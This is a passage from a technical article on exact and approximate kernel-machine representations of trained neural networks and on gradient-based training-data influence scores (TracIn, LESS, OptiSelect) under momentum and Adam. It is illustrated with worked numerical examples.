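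By time 10, the output is still 2.60, but the contributions have grown to +18.08 and −15.48. The two points' loss gradients are nonzero at the final weight but cancel each other, so the contributions keep growing in opposite directions. The size of a contribution therefore depends partly on how long training continued after the model had converged.

### How the weights come to depend on the query

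The path kernel is the tangent kernel added up along the path of the weights:

P(x, i) = ∫ Θₜ(x, i) dt

It is symmetric and positive semi-definite because it is a sum of functions with both properties. To bring it into the additive formula, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by it:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σ αᵢ(x)·P(x, i), where αᵢ(x) = −(∫ ℓ′ₜ(i)·Θₜ(x, i) dt) ÷ P(x, i)

This step keeps the kernel symmetric by moving the loss derivatives into the weights. Each weight is minus the training point's loss derivative, averaged over training with each moment counted in proportion to Θₜ(x, i). The weight therefore depends on x.

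For example, a training point i might have a loss derivative of −2 early in training and −1 later, and two queries might resemble it at different times.

| Query | Θ with i, early | Θ with i, later | Path kernel | Contribution of i to the output | Weight of i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2·1 + 1·3 = 5 | 1.25 |
| z | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 | 1.75 |

The path kernel between i and each query is 4, but training on i raised the output by 7 at z and by only 5 at the other query. The increase was larger at z because z resembled i most when i had its larger loss derivative. No single fixed weight on i, multiplied by the kernel value, can therefore give both increases.

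In a remark after the proof, Domingos concedes that the weights and the constant depend on x, unlike in a typical kernel machine. Starting from a model that gives the same output for every input removes the constant's dependence on x. He argues that the weights play a similar role to those in a support vector machine, since examples to which the loss was more sensitive during training get larger weights. That is a fair description of the weights for one query, but they can still change from one query to the next.

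This matters because almost any model would count as a kernel machine if the weights did not have to be fixed. For example, one could multiply and divide by the similarity of two images' file names instead of by the path kernel. As long as that similarity was never zero, the formula would have the same form and give exactly the same outputs. The path kernel is a more sensible choice, but the algebra does not require it.

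The weights can also be misleading, because the tangent kernel may be negative at some moments. Suppose ℓ′(i) is −1 and then −3, while Θ(x, i) is 2 and then −1. The "average" loss derivative is then +1, although the loss derivative was never positive. If Θ(x, i) is instead 1 and then −1, with the same loss derivatives, the path kernel is zero and the weight is undefined, even though training on i lowered the output at x by 2.

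Courtois and colleagues find the dependence of the weights on x hard to interpret, and recommend stopping at the additive formula. They point out that at each moment, the output's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine with kernel Θₜ and weights −ℓ′ₜ(i). The final model adds up these kernel machines. Since each has its own kernel and weights, the total need not be a kernel machine with one kernel and one weight per training point.

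Domingos also argues that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations. In his account, a deep network relies on predefined features, which are the gradients of a predefined function. But the gradients in the path kernel are taken at weights found by training, so the features depend on the data as well as on the function the designer chose.

Because of the theorem, Courtois and colleagues expect networks to fail far from their training data. They tested this by training networks to fill in a shape from its outline. A standard image network reached almost 100% accuracy on shapes like those in its training set. On a more complex shape, its answer and the correct one overlapped in only 51% of their combined area. In a one-dimensional version of the task, however, a small network with a suitable structure learned the exact rule. After training on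 rows with 10 border pixels, its error on 100,000 rows with 20 border pixels was about 10⁻⁷. The additive formula applies to both kinds of network, so it can't explain why only one extrapolated.

### Fixed weights when the loss derivative keeps its sign

The alternative is to leave the loss derivative inside the integral. Domingos notes in another remark that if the kernel includes ℓ′ₜ(i), every weight becomes −1. But the resulting function is no longer a kernel, because its value for a training point with itself is negative if the output there was too low throughout training.

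In *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) avoid the negative values by keeping the size of the loss derivative inside the integral and moving its sign into the weight. Their main results concern infinitely wide networks, but this result (Theorem G.1 in their appendix) applies to networks of any width.

Their training objective includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the last layer's weights. The output is linear in those weights, so the dot product of the weights with the output's gradient in them is the output itself. The penalty therefore adds −λ·f(x) to the rate of change:

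df(x)/dt = −λ·f(x) − Σ ℓ′ₜ(i)·Θₜ(x, i)

Moving the first term to the left, multiplying both sides by e^(λt) and integrating gives

f_T(x) = e^(−λT)·f₀(x) − Σ ∫ e^(−λ(T−t))·ℓ′ₜ(i)·Θₜ(x, i) dt

This is the additive formula with a factor that makes older contributions count for less. Without a penalty, λ is zero and the factor disappears.

Now write each loss derivative as its sign times its size, |ℓ′ₜ(i)|. If the sign stays the same throughout training, it can leave the integral:

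f_T(x) = e^(−λT)·f₀(x) + Σ αᵢ·K(x, i), where K(x, i) = ∫ e^(−λ(T−t))·|ℓ′ₜ(i)|·Θₜ(x, i) dt

Each weight αᵢ is +1 if training raises the output at i and −1 if training lowers it. The weight does not depend on the query.

Whether the sign stays constant depends on the loss and on which quantity counts as the model's output. In the table, y is a label of +1 or −1, and p is the predicted probability of the correct class.

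| Loss | Output | Loss derivative | Constant sign? | Constant size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | prediction | prediction − label | only if the prediction never crosses the label | no |
| Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f) | raw score f | −y while y·f is below 1, then 0 | yes, until it reaches 0 | only while y·f is below 1 |
| Logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f)) | raw score f | −y/(1 + e^(y·f)) | yes | no |
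| Cross-entropy, −log p | p | −1/p | yes | no |
| Cross-entropy, −log p | log p | −1 | yes | yes |

Chen and colleagues name the hinge and logistic losses as cases where their assumption holds. With the hinge loss, though, the derivative becomes zero once a point is far enough on the correct side. The formula still holds if the point started with a nonzero derivative, because the size inside the integral becomes zero too. But a point that starts with a zero derivative would get a weight of zero, which is wrong if its derivative later becomes nonzero. Using the label y as the weight avoids this problem.

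With squared error, the sign of ℓ′(a) can change even when the steps are infinitely small. If a were the only training point in the one-weight example, its output would approach the label of 1 without crossing it. But training on b as well raises the output at a to 2.6, so ℓ′(a) goes from −1 to +1.6. A weight fixed by the initial sign would count a as pushing its output up, even during the long period when a was pushing it down.

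### Whether the result is a kernel

Chen and colleagues argue in their appendix that K is a valid kernel because it is a nonnegative sum of positive definite kernels. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) object in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that |ℓ′ₜ(i)| depends on only one of the two inputs, so K is asymmetric and therefore not a kernel.

A run with two moments and no penalty is enough to test the claim.

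| Quantity | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Θ(a, b) | 1 | 3 |
| Size of ℓ′(a) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Size of ℓ′(b) | 0.1 | 1 |

With a as the training point and b as the query, K is 1·1 + 0.1·3 = 1.3. With b as the training point and a as the query, it is 0.1·1 + 1·3 = 3.1. The two directions differ even though the tangent kernel is symmetric at both moments and the loss derivatives never change sign. This is because the model had mostly learned a by the time the two points strongly resembled each other, while b's loss derivative was large at that point.

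Bell and colleagues are therefore right about symmetry, but they also grant that K is positive semi-definite, which is not always true. Suppose a and b are two copies of the same image with different labels. Each copy's tangent kernel with itself then equals Θ(a, b), so it is also 1 and then 3. With queries as rows and training points as columns, both rows of K are (1.3, 3.1).

Setting a = −2 and b = 1 in the test for positive semi-definiteness gives 5.2 − 2.6 − 6.2 + 3.1 = −0.5. The total is negative, so K fails both conditions.

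The argument from nonnegative sums fails because it requires the same multiplier for every pair of points. Multiplying a whole Gram matrix by 0.1 gives another Gram matrix, but multiplying only its second column by 0.1 generally does not.

Chen and colleagues make the same concession in a remark in the main text of their paper, which limits the kernel to cases where |ℓ′| is constant because otherwise it isn't symmetric. This remark contradicts the unqualified claim in their appendix. In their experiment, they trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1s, using the hinge loss and starting from outputs of zero. The corresponding kernel machine closely matched the network, and they used it to bound the network's error on new images. They did this only for the initial stage of training, when the loss derivatives had not yet changed, so the experiment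 stayed within the limit.

A constant sign still fixes each training point's weight at +1 or −1, so the direction in which the point pushes its own output doesn't vary with the query or with time. It also makes K(x, i) easy to read as the amount of influence, which is large when the point had a large loss derivative while it resembled the query. But a constant sign does not make the similarity symmetric or give the data a common feature space, so theorems about kernel machines that rely on such a space do not apply.

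### A condition for a symmetric kernel with fixed weights

Bell and colleagues prove that a constant loss derivative is sufficient for a single kernel machine, and use this in their own construction, which handles finite steps. They leave open which other conditions would suffice. A looser condition follows from the additive formula, though it is derived here rather than cited from these papers.

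Suppose the loss derivative factors into a part for the point and a part for time:

ℓ′ₜ(i) = u(i)·v(t), with v(t) never negative

The part for the point doesn't change during training, so it can leave the integral:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σ u(i)·∫ v(t)·Θₜ(x, i) dt

The integral is now a kernel. It is symmetric because v(t) doesn't depend on either point, and positive semi-definite because it adds up kernels with the same nonnegative multiplier for every pair. The weight on training point i is −u(i) for every query. If f₀(x) is the same for all inputs, the model is a kernel machine in the strict sense. Essentially the same result holds with a penalty on the last layer, because the penalty's fading factor depends only on time and can be included in v(t).

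The condition holds if all the rows are proportional in a table of loss derivatives with one row per training point and one column per moment. In the two-moment example, the rows are (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), ignoring signs, so the condition fails. If they were (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), it would hold, with v equal to 1 at the first moment and 0.5 at the second. The kernel would be 1·1 + 0.5·3 = 2.5 in both directions, and the weights would have sizes 1 and 2.

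Output influence would still be asymmetric in that case: 2.5 for a's influence on b and 5 for b's influence on a. But the whole imbalance would come from the fixed weights, just as it comes from the ratio of the loss derivatives in a single step. The factoring only separates how closely two points match from how heavily training weighted each one.

The condition holds when the loss derivative is constant, and early in training with the hinge loss. It also holds for squared error if the gap between prediction and label shrinks at the same relative rate for every training point. That is unlikely in practice because real networks learn some examples long before others. If a has the larger loss derivative early in training and b has the larger one later, their rows can't be proportional.

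Factoring is sufficient for symmetry but not necessary. If the tangent kernel stays constant during training, as in the infinitely wide networks of Jacot and colleagues, it can be taken outside the integral. The kernel is then Θ itself, and the weight on point i is minus the integral of its loss derivative over time. Asymmetry of this kind therefore requires both a changing tangent kernel and loss derivatives that change at different rates.

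The last-layer penalty of Chen and colleagues gives another exception if training continues until the weights settle. The fading factor then removes the initial output and everything that happened early on, and in the period that remains, neither the tangent kernel nor the loss derivatives change. What is left is

f(x) = −(1/λ)·Σ ℓ′(i)·Θ(x, i)

with everything taken at the final weights. This is a kernel machine with a symmetric kernel and fixed weights, and it closely resembles representer point selection, which uses only the last layer's part of Θ.

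Both versions give the same output because the contributions from the earlier layers add up to zero across the training data once the weights have converged. But those contributions need not be zero for each training point, so the two versions can attribute that output to the training points differently.

### Random batches, momentum and rescaled steps

The derivation so far assumes that every step uses all the training data. For random batches, Domingos multiplies each term by a factor that is 1 when point i is in the current batch and 0 otherwise, and notes that this makes the path kernel random. Like the loss derivative, this factor depends on the training point and not on the test point. If it is included in the path kernel, even that kernel becomes asymmetric, because swapping the two points changes which steps count, as in the ideal form of TracIn.

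Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, avoid the switch by averaging over the random choice of batches. (This is not the Guo who proposed lpNTK.) They approximate training by a continuous random process and prove that the expected output follows the additive formula up to an error of order η. The tangent kernel in this formula is evaluated at the same weights for both points and covers the same moments in training for every pair, so the comparison is symmetric again.

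The result describes an average over many possible runs, but an investigator usually wants to explain the one model that a particular run produced. The proof also requires the network to be smooth in its weights. This excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, except within regions where the same units stay active.

Guo and colleagues leave the loss derivative inside the integral, where averaging does not remove it. They describe the result as a kernel-machine representation, but acknowledge that its coefficients depend on both the training data and the input, unlike those in conventional kernel methods. The result is therefore a kernel machine only in the loose sense of Domingos's theorem.

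Their treatment of momentum reveals another source of asymmetry. With momentum, each step combines the current gradient with earlier ones, whose share shrinks as they age. A training point's gradient from an earlier time s therefore still moves the weights at a later time t, when the query has a different gradient. The formula compares the two with

Θₜ,ₛ(x, i) = ∇fₜ(x)·∇fₛ(i)

and multiplies the result by a factor that fades with the time between s and t. Swapping the points changes which gradient comes from the earlier time.

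Suppose a model has a single weight, and during training its output gradient goes from 1 to 2 at a and from 3 to 1 at b. The influence of a on b multiplies the earlier gradient at a by the later gradient at b, which gives 1·1 = 1. Swapping the roles gives 3·2 = 6 for the influence of b on a. The two influences would differ even if the loss derivative were constant.

In practice, this asymmetry may be small, because at a common momentum setting of β = 0.9, a gradient's influence on the weights fades over roughly ten steps, and the output gradients usually change little in that time. The theorem's formula is informative only if β moves closer to 1 as the learning rate η shrinks. For a fixed β and a fixed training time, the whole contribution of the training data in the formula is of order η, the same as the error.

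The optimiser RMSprop takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients were large. In the version of the formula that Guo and colleagues derive for it, each entry of the dot product is multiplied by a positive factor that is the same for both points, so the comparison at any one moment remains symmetric and positive semi-definite. These factors depend on the gradients of the training data, but the formula does not separately count a training point's effect on them. Adam, a widely used optimiser, combines this rescaling with momentum, which can make its comparisons asymmetric.

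## Finite training steps and the exact path kernel

The additive formula assumes infinitely small steps. In a finite step, the algorithm computes each training point's gradient once, at the starting weights, and uses it for the whole step. The test point's gradient isn't used to choose the step, and it changes as the weights change. The comparison of the two gradients is therefore asymmetric, even with plain gradient descent and equal loss derivatives at both points.

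### An exact formula for one step

Bell and colleagues derive the change in the output over a step without assuming that the step is small. Suppose step s moves the weights from wₛ to wₛ₊₁, and join the two by a straight line:

w(r) = wₛ + r·(wₛ₊₁ − wₛ), with r going from 0 to 1

As r grows, the output at x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·(wₛ₊₁ − wₛ), where ∇f(x) is the gradient at w(r). The difference wₛ₊₁ − wₛ does not depend on r. It equals −η·Σ ℓ′ₛ(i)·∇fₛ(i), where the sum runs over the training points and the subscript s means that the weights are those at the start of the step. Integrating over r therefore averages the test gradient and leaves the training gradients alone:

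change in f(x) = −η·Σ ℓ′ₛ(i)·Eₛ(x, i), where Eₛ(x, i) = (average of ∇f(x) over the step)·∇fₛ(i)

This looks like the earlier formula for output influence, with Eₛ in place of the tangent kernel, but it has no error term. Adding up the changes over all the steps gives the final output:

f_final(x) = f₀(x) − η·Σₛ Σᵢ ℓ′ₛ(i)·Eₛ(x, i)

For example, let f(x) = wx + w²x², with a single weight w, and suppose one step takes w from 0 to 1. The gradient of the output is x + 2wx². During the step, it rises from 1 to 3 at x = 1, with an average of 2, and from 2 to 10 at x = 2, with an average of 6.

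The comparison is 2·2 = 4 with test input 1 and training input 2, but 6·1 = 6 with the roles exchanged. The tangent kernel at the start of the step is 1·2 = 2 in both directions.

These values match the actual outputs, since the step raises the output at input 1 from 0 to 2 and the output at input 2 from 0 to 6. If input 2 was the training point, its gradient is 2, so −η·ℓ′ was 0.5 to move the weight by 1, and 0.5·4 gives the rise of 2 at input 1. If input 1 was the training point, −η·ℓ′ was 1, and 1·6 gives the rise of 6 at input 2. The tangent kernel would give rises of only 1 at input 1 and 2 at input 2.

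### Smaller steps close the gap

Now let the weight cover the same distance in several equal steps. The table gives the comparison averaged over the steps.

| Steps from 0 to 1 | Test input 1, training input 2 | Test input 2, training input 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 12.52 | 12.72 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 13.25 | 13.27 | 0.02 |
| Infinitely many | 13.33 | 13.33 | 0 |

Both columns rise because training with shorter steps recomputes the training gradient more often, and gradients in this model grow with w. The gap between the columns is twice the step length, so it vanishes as the step length shrinks to zero and the comparison becomes the symmetric path kernel.

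Bell and colleagues bound the difference between the averaged gradient and the starting gradient by the learning rate times a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. The relevant constant is the one for the model's gradient. The bound must also include the size of the loss gradient, because the two together determine how far the test gradient can change during a step. If the model is linear in its weights, its gradients stay constant, so steps of any length give a symmetric comparison.

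They also state that the comparison is a kernel if and only if the averaged gradient equals the starting gradient for every input. The "only if" is too strong. For f(x) = (w + w²)·x and the same step from w = 0 to w = 1, the averaged gradient is 2x and the starting gradient is x, but the comparison is 2·x·x′, which is a valid kernel. The symmetry breaks when the gradients of different inputs change by different proportions or in different directions.

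### The total is exact, but the shares depend on the path

The weights of a real model jump from wₛ to wₛ₊₁, so the straight line between them is used only for the calculation. Bell and colleagues point out that other paths between the same two points, such as changing one weight at a time, are equally valid and reproduce the same outputs.

But different paths can give a training point different shares of the change in output. Suppose the output at x is w₁·w₂, and a step moves both weights from 0 to 1. The first training point causes all of the change in w₁, and the second causes all of the change in w₂. Along the straight line, both entries of the test gradient average 0.5, so each training point gets half of the rise in the output. If w₁ moves first, it has no effect while w₂ is still 0, so the second training point gets all of the rise. The first training point gets all of it if w₂ moves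 first.

The straight line is a natural choice because it treats all the weights alike. But exactness applies to the sum over the training points, so it doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are the only correct ones. Both this ambiguity and the asymmetry disappear in the limit of small steps.

### The algorithm

To compute the formula for a classifier, Bell and colleagues proceed as follows:

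1. Save the weights before every training step.
2. For each step, load the starting weights and compute the gradient of every class output at every training point.
3. Choose T evenly spaced points along the line to the next set of weights, compute the test point's gradients at each of them, and average the results.
4. Take the dot product of each averaged test gradient with each training gradient. With K classes, this gives a K × K table for every training point.
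5. Multiply by the training point's loss derivatives at the start of the step.
6. Add up the results over the steps and training points, multiply by −η, and add the initial output.

The only approximation is in the averaging, which becomes more accurate as T grows. The method takes a lot of computation, though, because it needs the training gradients at every step, while TracIn uses gradients from a handful of checkpoints. The training gradients do not depend on the test point, so one could reuse them, but storing them takes one number per weight for every class, training point and step.

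The derivation also covers random batches, since the sum then includes only the points in each batch. Bell and colleagues extend it to other first-order methods whose updates combine gradients from subsets of the training data, including methods that reuse gradients from earlier steps.

### Labelling each input as training or test

The function Eₛ describes the model exactly, but it is not a kernel because it treats its two inputs differently. Bell and colleagues obtain a kernel by tagging every input as "training" or "test" and letting its feature vector depend on the tag. At fraction r of a step, a training input's feature vector is its gradient at the start of the step, and a test input's is its gradient at w(r). The exact path kernel for the step is the dot product of the two feature vectors, averaged over r.

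One rule now produces the feature vector for both inputs, so the function is symmetric. It is positive semi-definite because it averages ordinary dot products. The Gram matrix for the example shows what this achieves:

| | 1, training | 2, training | 1, test | 2, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1, training** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **2, training** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| **1, test** | 2 | 4 | 4.33 | 13.33 |
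| **2, test** | 6 | 12 | 13.33 | 41.33 |

The matrix is symmetric, as a kernel requires, so its entry for "1, test" and "2, training" is 4 in either order. But exchanging the roles of the points also exchanges their tags, which gives the entry for "2, test" and "1, training", and that entry is still 6. Symmetry does not require these two entries to be equal, because they are for different pairs of tagged inputs.

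The repair therefore allows theorems about kernels to be used, but only on tagged inputs. The influence of a on b can still differ from the influence of b on a.

An input's tag must also depend on whether the input is being trained on or queried, not on whether it belongs to the training set. In their appendix, Bell and colleagues instead give the training gradient to every input in the training set. If we query the output at training input 2 after a step on that same input, their rule gives a comparison of 2·2 = 4. The correct value is 2·6 = 12, because the queried input should have the averaged gradient of 6. Their rule would therefore predict that the output rises by 2, when it actually rises by 6.

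With two tagged copies of each point, any score that is the dot product of one vector for the test point and another for the training point becomes a kernel. This holds however different the two vectors are, so we learn little about the data from it.

### One kernel machine for each step

As with infinitely small steps, the trained model's output is its initial output plus a sum of kernel machines. Each step now contributes one machine, which uses the exact path kernel for that step and gives training point i a weight of −η·ℓ′ₛ(i). Bell and colleagues call this an ensemble.

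If the loss derivatives stay constant, the ensemble becomes a single kernel machine, as the factoring condition would suggest. (In the main text, their theorem puts the loss derivative into both the kernel and the weights, which counts it twice. The appendix counts it once.)

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets this requirement when the outputs are log-probabilities, so Bell and colleagues count the softmax and the logarithm as the last part of the network. The loss derivative is then −1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Writing y for the label of training point i, this gives

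log p_k(x) = b + η·Σᵢ Σₛ (average of ∇log p_k(x) over step s)·∇log p_y(i)

where the training gradient is again the one at the start of the step. Every training point has the same weight, η. Whatever distinguishes one training point from another must therefore be in the kernel.

The residual becomes part of the kernel. In a two-class model, the gradient of log p_y(i) is the gradient of the raw score in favour of the correct class, multiplied by the residual, 1 − p_y(i). When the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, this factor is 0.5. At a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so the kernel value is fifty times smaller even if the raw-score gradients have not changed. The kernel value can therefore be low because the model had already learned the training point, even if the point is similar to the query.

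The kernel also depends on class. For the query, it uses the gradient for class k, the class whose log-probability is being explained. For the training point, it uses the gradient for that point's label. Each argument of the kernel is therefore an input and a class, plus a tag. A step on a training point with a different label usually changes the log-probability of class k too, but treating each class output as a separate kernel machine, as one passage in the appendix suggests, would leave out such points.

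When k is the query's own label, both gradients are loss gradients with the sign reversed. The kernel is then the checkpoint form of TracIn with a checkpoint at every step, except that it averages the test gradient. As the steps shrink, the kernel therefore becomes symmetric in the same way as loss influence.

If tags are allowed, every other loss also gives a single kernel machine. One can define the training copy's feature vector as ℓ′ₛ(i)·∇fₛ(i) and leave the test copy's unchanged. Every training point then has weight −η, and the function on tagged inputs is still a kernel. This works for both squared error and cross-entropy, which suggests that a constant loss derivative matters only if one wants the two copies' feature vectors to agree in the limit of small steps.

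### A constant initial output

A single kernel machine also needs the same initial output for every input. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting all final-layer weights to zero before training. The network then gives every class the same probability for every input, so the constant is the logarithm of one over the number of classes, or about −2.30 for ten classes.

Without this, one can use the average initial output on the training data as the constant, but the result is only approximate. A fine-tuned model's initial output already reflects most of what the model can do, so the formula can explain only what fine-tuning changed.

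### Testing the formula

Bell and colleagues first tested the formula on an artificial problem with three classes. They drew 1,000 points per class in 100 dimensions from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The class centres were (1, 4), (4, 1) and (5, 5) in the first two dimensions and zero in the rest. They trained a network with one hidden layer on the full dataset at every step, using cross-entropy loss, and averaged the test gradients over 100 points per step. For 100 test points, the kernel machine's outputs matched the network's to machine precision.

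The match shows that the calculation is feasible and that the averaging converges. It does not test a hypothesis about neural networks, because the formula has to hold.

In another experiment, they trained a convolutional network on MNIST, again using all the training data and saving the weights at each step. They then compared the network's predictions with the formula's, averaging the test gradient over 1, 10 or 200 points per step. The predictions differed visibly with one point and matched closely with 200.

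The one-point version uses the starting gradient for both inputs, so it adds up the tangent kernel at the start of each step and is symmetric without any tags. The mismatch on MNIST is therefore the error that this symmetric form accumulates over a whole training run. It is less clear how large the mismatch would be in ordinary training, because it depends on the length of the steps, and these steps used gradients summed over the whole dataset.

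### What the kernel values reflect

For the artificial problem, Bell and colleagues also plotted the kernel values of all the training points for three test points at the class centres. The values were not proportional to the distance between training and test points. Some training points, mostly near the boundaries between classes, had slightly higher values than the rest of their class. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the late stages of training, when only the points that the model still gets wrong contribute much to the gradient. The kernel values therefore include the effect of the residual.

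They conclude that most contributions to a prediction measure an overall change in the network's internal representation. In their view, the network uses the whole dataset to learn a transformation of the input space that makes classification trivial. If so, it is normal for many training points from across the dataset to make moderate contributions, and the point with the highest value may not closely match the query. The evidence is a plot for three test points in a simple problem, so it supports this reading but does not settle it.

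They also used the kernel in a Gaussian process, which turns kernel values into predictions with a margin of uncertainty. In most directions, the predictions became more certain further from the training data, the opposite of what a kernel designer would normally want. The tagging repair makes the calculation valid but cannot correct this behavior.

### Splitting up predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs

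In later work with Geyer, Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, drops the tags and accepts that the comparison is not a kernel. The formula then needs neither a constant initial output nor a constant loss derivative. It splits any prediction into the initial prediction and a "learned adjustment", which is a sum of separate contributions from each training point at each step. (The theorem has a plus sign in front of this sum, but its proof correctly arrives at a minus.)

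Bell applies this to inputs unlike the training data. If a test input's gradient is orthogonal to every training gradient throughout the run, each contribution is zero, and training does not change the model's output for that input. A detector could therefore measure how much of a test input's gradient lies in the directions the training gradients cover. Bell argues that several existing detectors do something close to this, using only some of those directions.

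As a proof of concept, Bell keeps only the main directions of the training gradients at the end of training. A histogram compares the lengths of the projected gradients for handwritten digits, which the network had learned, and for images of clothing, which it had not. Bell does not compare the method's accuracy with that of other detectors. One advantage of the method is that it needs no label for the test input.

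Bell also calculates how a prediction would respond to small changes in the pixels of each training image. On MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels, about 94 independent directions account for 95% of this variation. The calculation includes only the altered image's own term in the formula, so the figure describes a direct effect along a fixed training path. Retraining with the altered image would also change the weights at every later step, and therefore the contributions of all the other images.

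### The order of the batches

A training point updates the model at particular steps, while test points are not part of the training sequence. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) therefore defines a "trajectory-specific" influence, which is the effect of removing a data point from one particular training step and leaving the rest of the sequence unchanged.

The model f(x) = wx from earlier sections shows how much this can matter. As in the TracIn example, b's label is 6, w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.2.

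| Order of the steps | Final w | Final w without the step on a | Effect of the step on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 2.44 | 2.40 | +0.04 |
| b, then a | 2.12 | 2.40 | −0.28 |

If a comes first, the model's output on a is too low, so the step on a raises w by 0.2. The step on b then removes four fifths of the effect of that increase. If a comes last, the model's output on a is already too high, so the step on a lowers w, and no later step weakens this effect. Training on a therefore raises or lowers the final w depending on its place in the order.

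An influence score that ignores the order must give both runs the same value. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* proposes a way to approximate the order-dependent effect without retraining. It reports that data used early or late in training affect the final model more than data used in the middle.

### Adam and the LESS score

Developers usually train large language models with Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, m for past gradients and v for their squares. It moves each weight in proportion to m divided by the square root of v. A training point affects the weights through this update, but the resulting change in a test point's loss depends on the test point's plain gradient.

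Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, build a score on this difference. Write Γ(a) for the update that Adam would make if a were the next training example:

Γ(a) = m ÷ √(v + ε), where m = β₁·m_old + (1 − β₁)·∇ℓ(a) and v = β₂·v_old + (1 − β₂)·∇ℓ(a)²

All the operations apply to each weight separately, ε is a small constant, and a correction for the first few steps is left out here. The score of training example a for validation example b is

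LESS score = Σ over checkpoints of η·cos(∇ℓ(b), Γ(a))

The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. A positive score means that a helps b, as in TracIn. Xia and colleagues use the cosine because the loss on a text averages over its tokens, which tends to give short answers larger gradients. With a plain dot product, the method selected too many short examples, and the resulting models were markedly worse.

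Momentum is one of three features that make this score asymmetric. Consider an example with a single weight, m_old = 1, β₁ = 0.9 and no division by √v. If the loss gradient is 1 at a and −2 at b, the update for a is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, which raises b's loss by 2 per unit of learning rate. The update for b is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which lowers a's loss by 0.7. So a harms b, but b appears to help a because the gradients of earlier examples are still in the average.

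The training example also affects v, and so the size of its own update. This matters most at the first step, when the correction makes Adam move every weight by about the same amount, however large the gradient is. If the loss gradients at a and b are 1 and 3, the update is about 1 in both cases. Training on a then lowers b's loss by 3, but training on b lowers a's loss by 1. Later in training, the effect is usually small because v averages over many steps.

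Finally, the cosine is asymmetric even if the rescaling is the same for both points. Suppose Adam multiplies the first entry of a gradient by 10 and the second by 1, and the loss gradients are (1, 1) at a and (0, 1) at b. The dot product is 1 in both directions, but the cosine is 0.10 when a is the training example and 0.71 when b is, because the rescaling greatly lengthens a's gradient and doesn't change b's.

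None of this is a problem for LESS, which only scores training examples by their influence on validation examples. Xia and colleagues first train a model briefly on a random 5% of the data to obtain m, v and the checkpoints. They then store a compressed Γ for each of about 270,000 training examples and compare it with the plain gradients of a few examples from the target task. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring 5% often gave better results than using all the data.

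They also conclude that the method finds examples that require the right kind of reasoning, rather than examples that merely look similar. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats and compared the plain loss gradients. After correcting for noise, they found a cosine similarity of about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same type of answer, and about 0 between versions of the same benchmark with different types of answer. The examples LESS chose showed a similar pattern. For a multiple-choice target, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the full data. Kim and colleagues accept that examples in the right format may well improve a model's results, but they object to how the scores are interpreted.

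### When an optimiser preserves symmetry

Applying the optimiser to the training gradient alone need not cause asymmetry. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026), in *OptiSelect*, use the fact that if c is a fixed list of multipliers, one per weight, then

(c × training gradient)·(test gradient) = (training gradient)·(c × test gradient)

The multipliers can go on either side as long as they are the same for all examples, so the calculation has to freeze v at its current value and leave out momentum. Fan and colleagues do this for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and derive similar rules for other optimisers. The table shows which of their rules give a symmetric dot product and which give a kernel when the optimiser's running averages are held fixed.

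| Optimiser | What the rule does to the training gradient | Symmetric? | Kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | divides each entry by a running estimate of its typical size | yes | yes |
| Sophia | divides each entry by an estimate of the loss's curvature | yes | yes |
| Muon, simplified | multiplies each layer's gradient by a matrix computed from past gradients | yes | yes |
| Lion, simplified | flips the sign of entries whose past average is negative | yes | no |
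| Lion, exact | mixes the gradient into the past average and keeps only the signs | no | no |

The simplified rule for Lion does not give a kernel because its multipliers can be −1, so an example can have a negative score with itself. The exact rule has a more serious defect, which Fan and colleagues call "sign collapse". If the past average is much larger than the new gradient, the signs are the same whichever training example comes next. The score then depends almost entirely on the test point and barely differs between training examples.

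They used the scores to choose training data for language models with 124 million and 720 million weights. At each step, they scored a larger set of candidates and trained on the most useful ones. The AdamW rule worked best even for models trained with Muon, so the score that follows the actual optimiser most closely is not always the most useful for choosing data.

The optimiser may also change which examples matter. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated each training example's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all possible subsets of the data, by retraining on random subsets, once with plain stochastic gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. However, such estimates are noisy, and two sets for the same optimiser might also disagree, so the low correlation cannot be attributed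 entirely to Adam.

Ding and colleagues then derived a score that compares the validation gradient with Adam's update, much as LESS does but with a dot product. Its correlation with the actual contributions under Adam was more than 0.99. For scores that assume plain gradient descent, they report a correlation of 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another. The Adam-based score is better on either figure, but how misleading the simpler score would be depends greatly on which figure is right.

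## What happens when a training point is removed or reweighted

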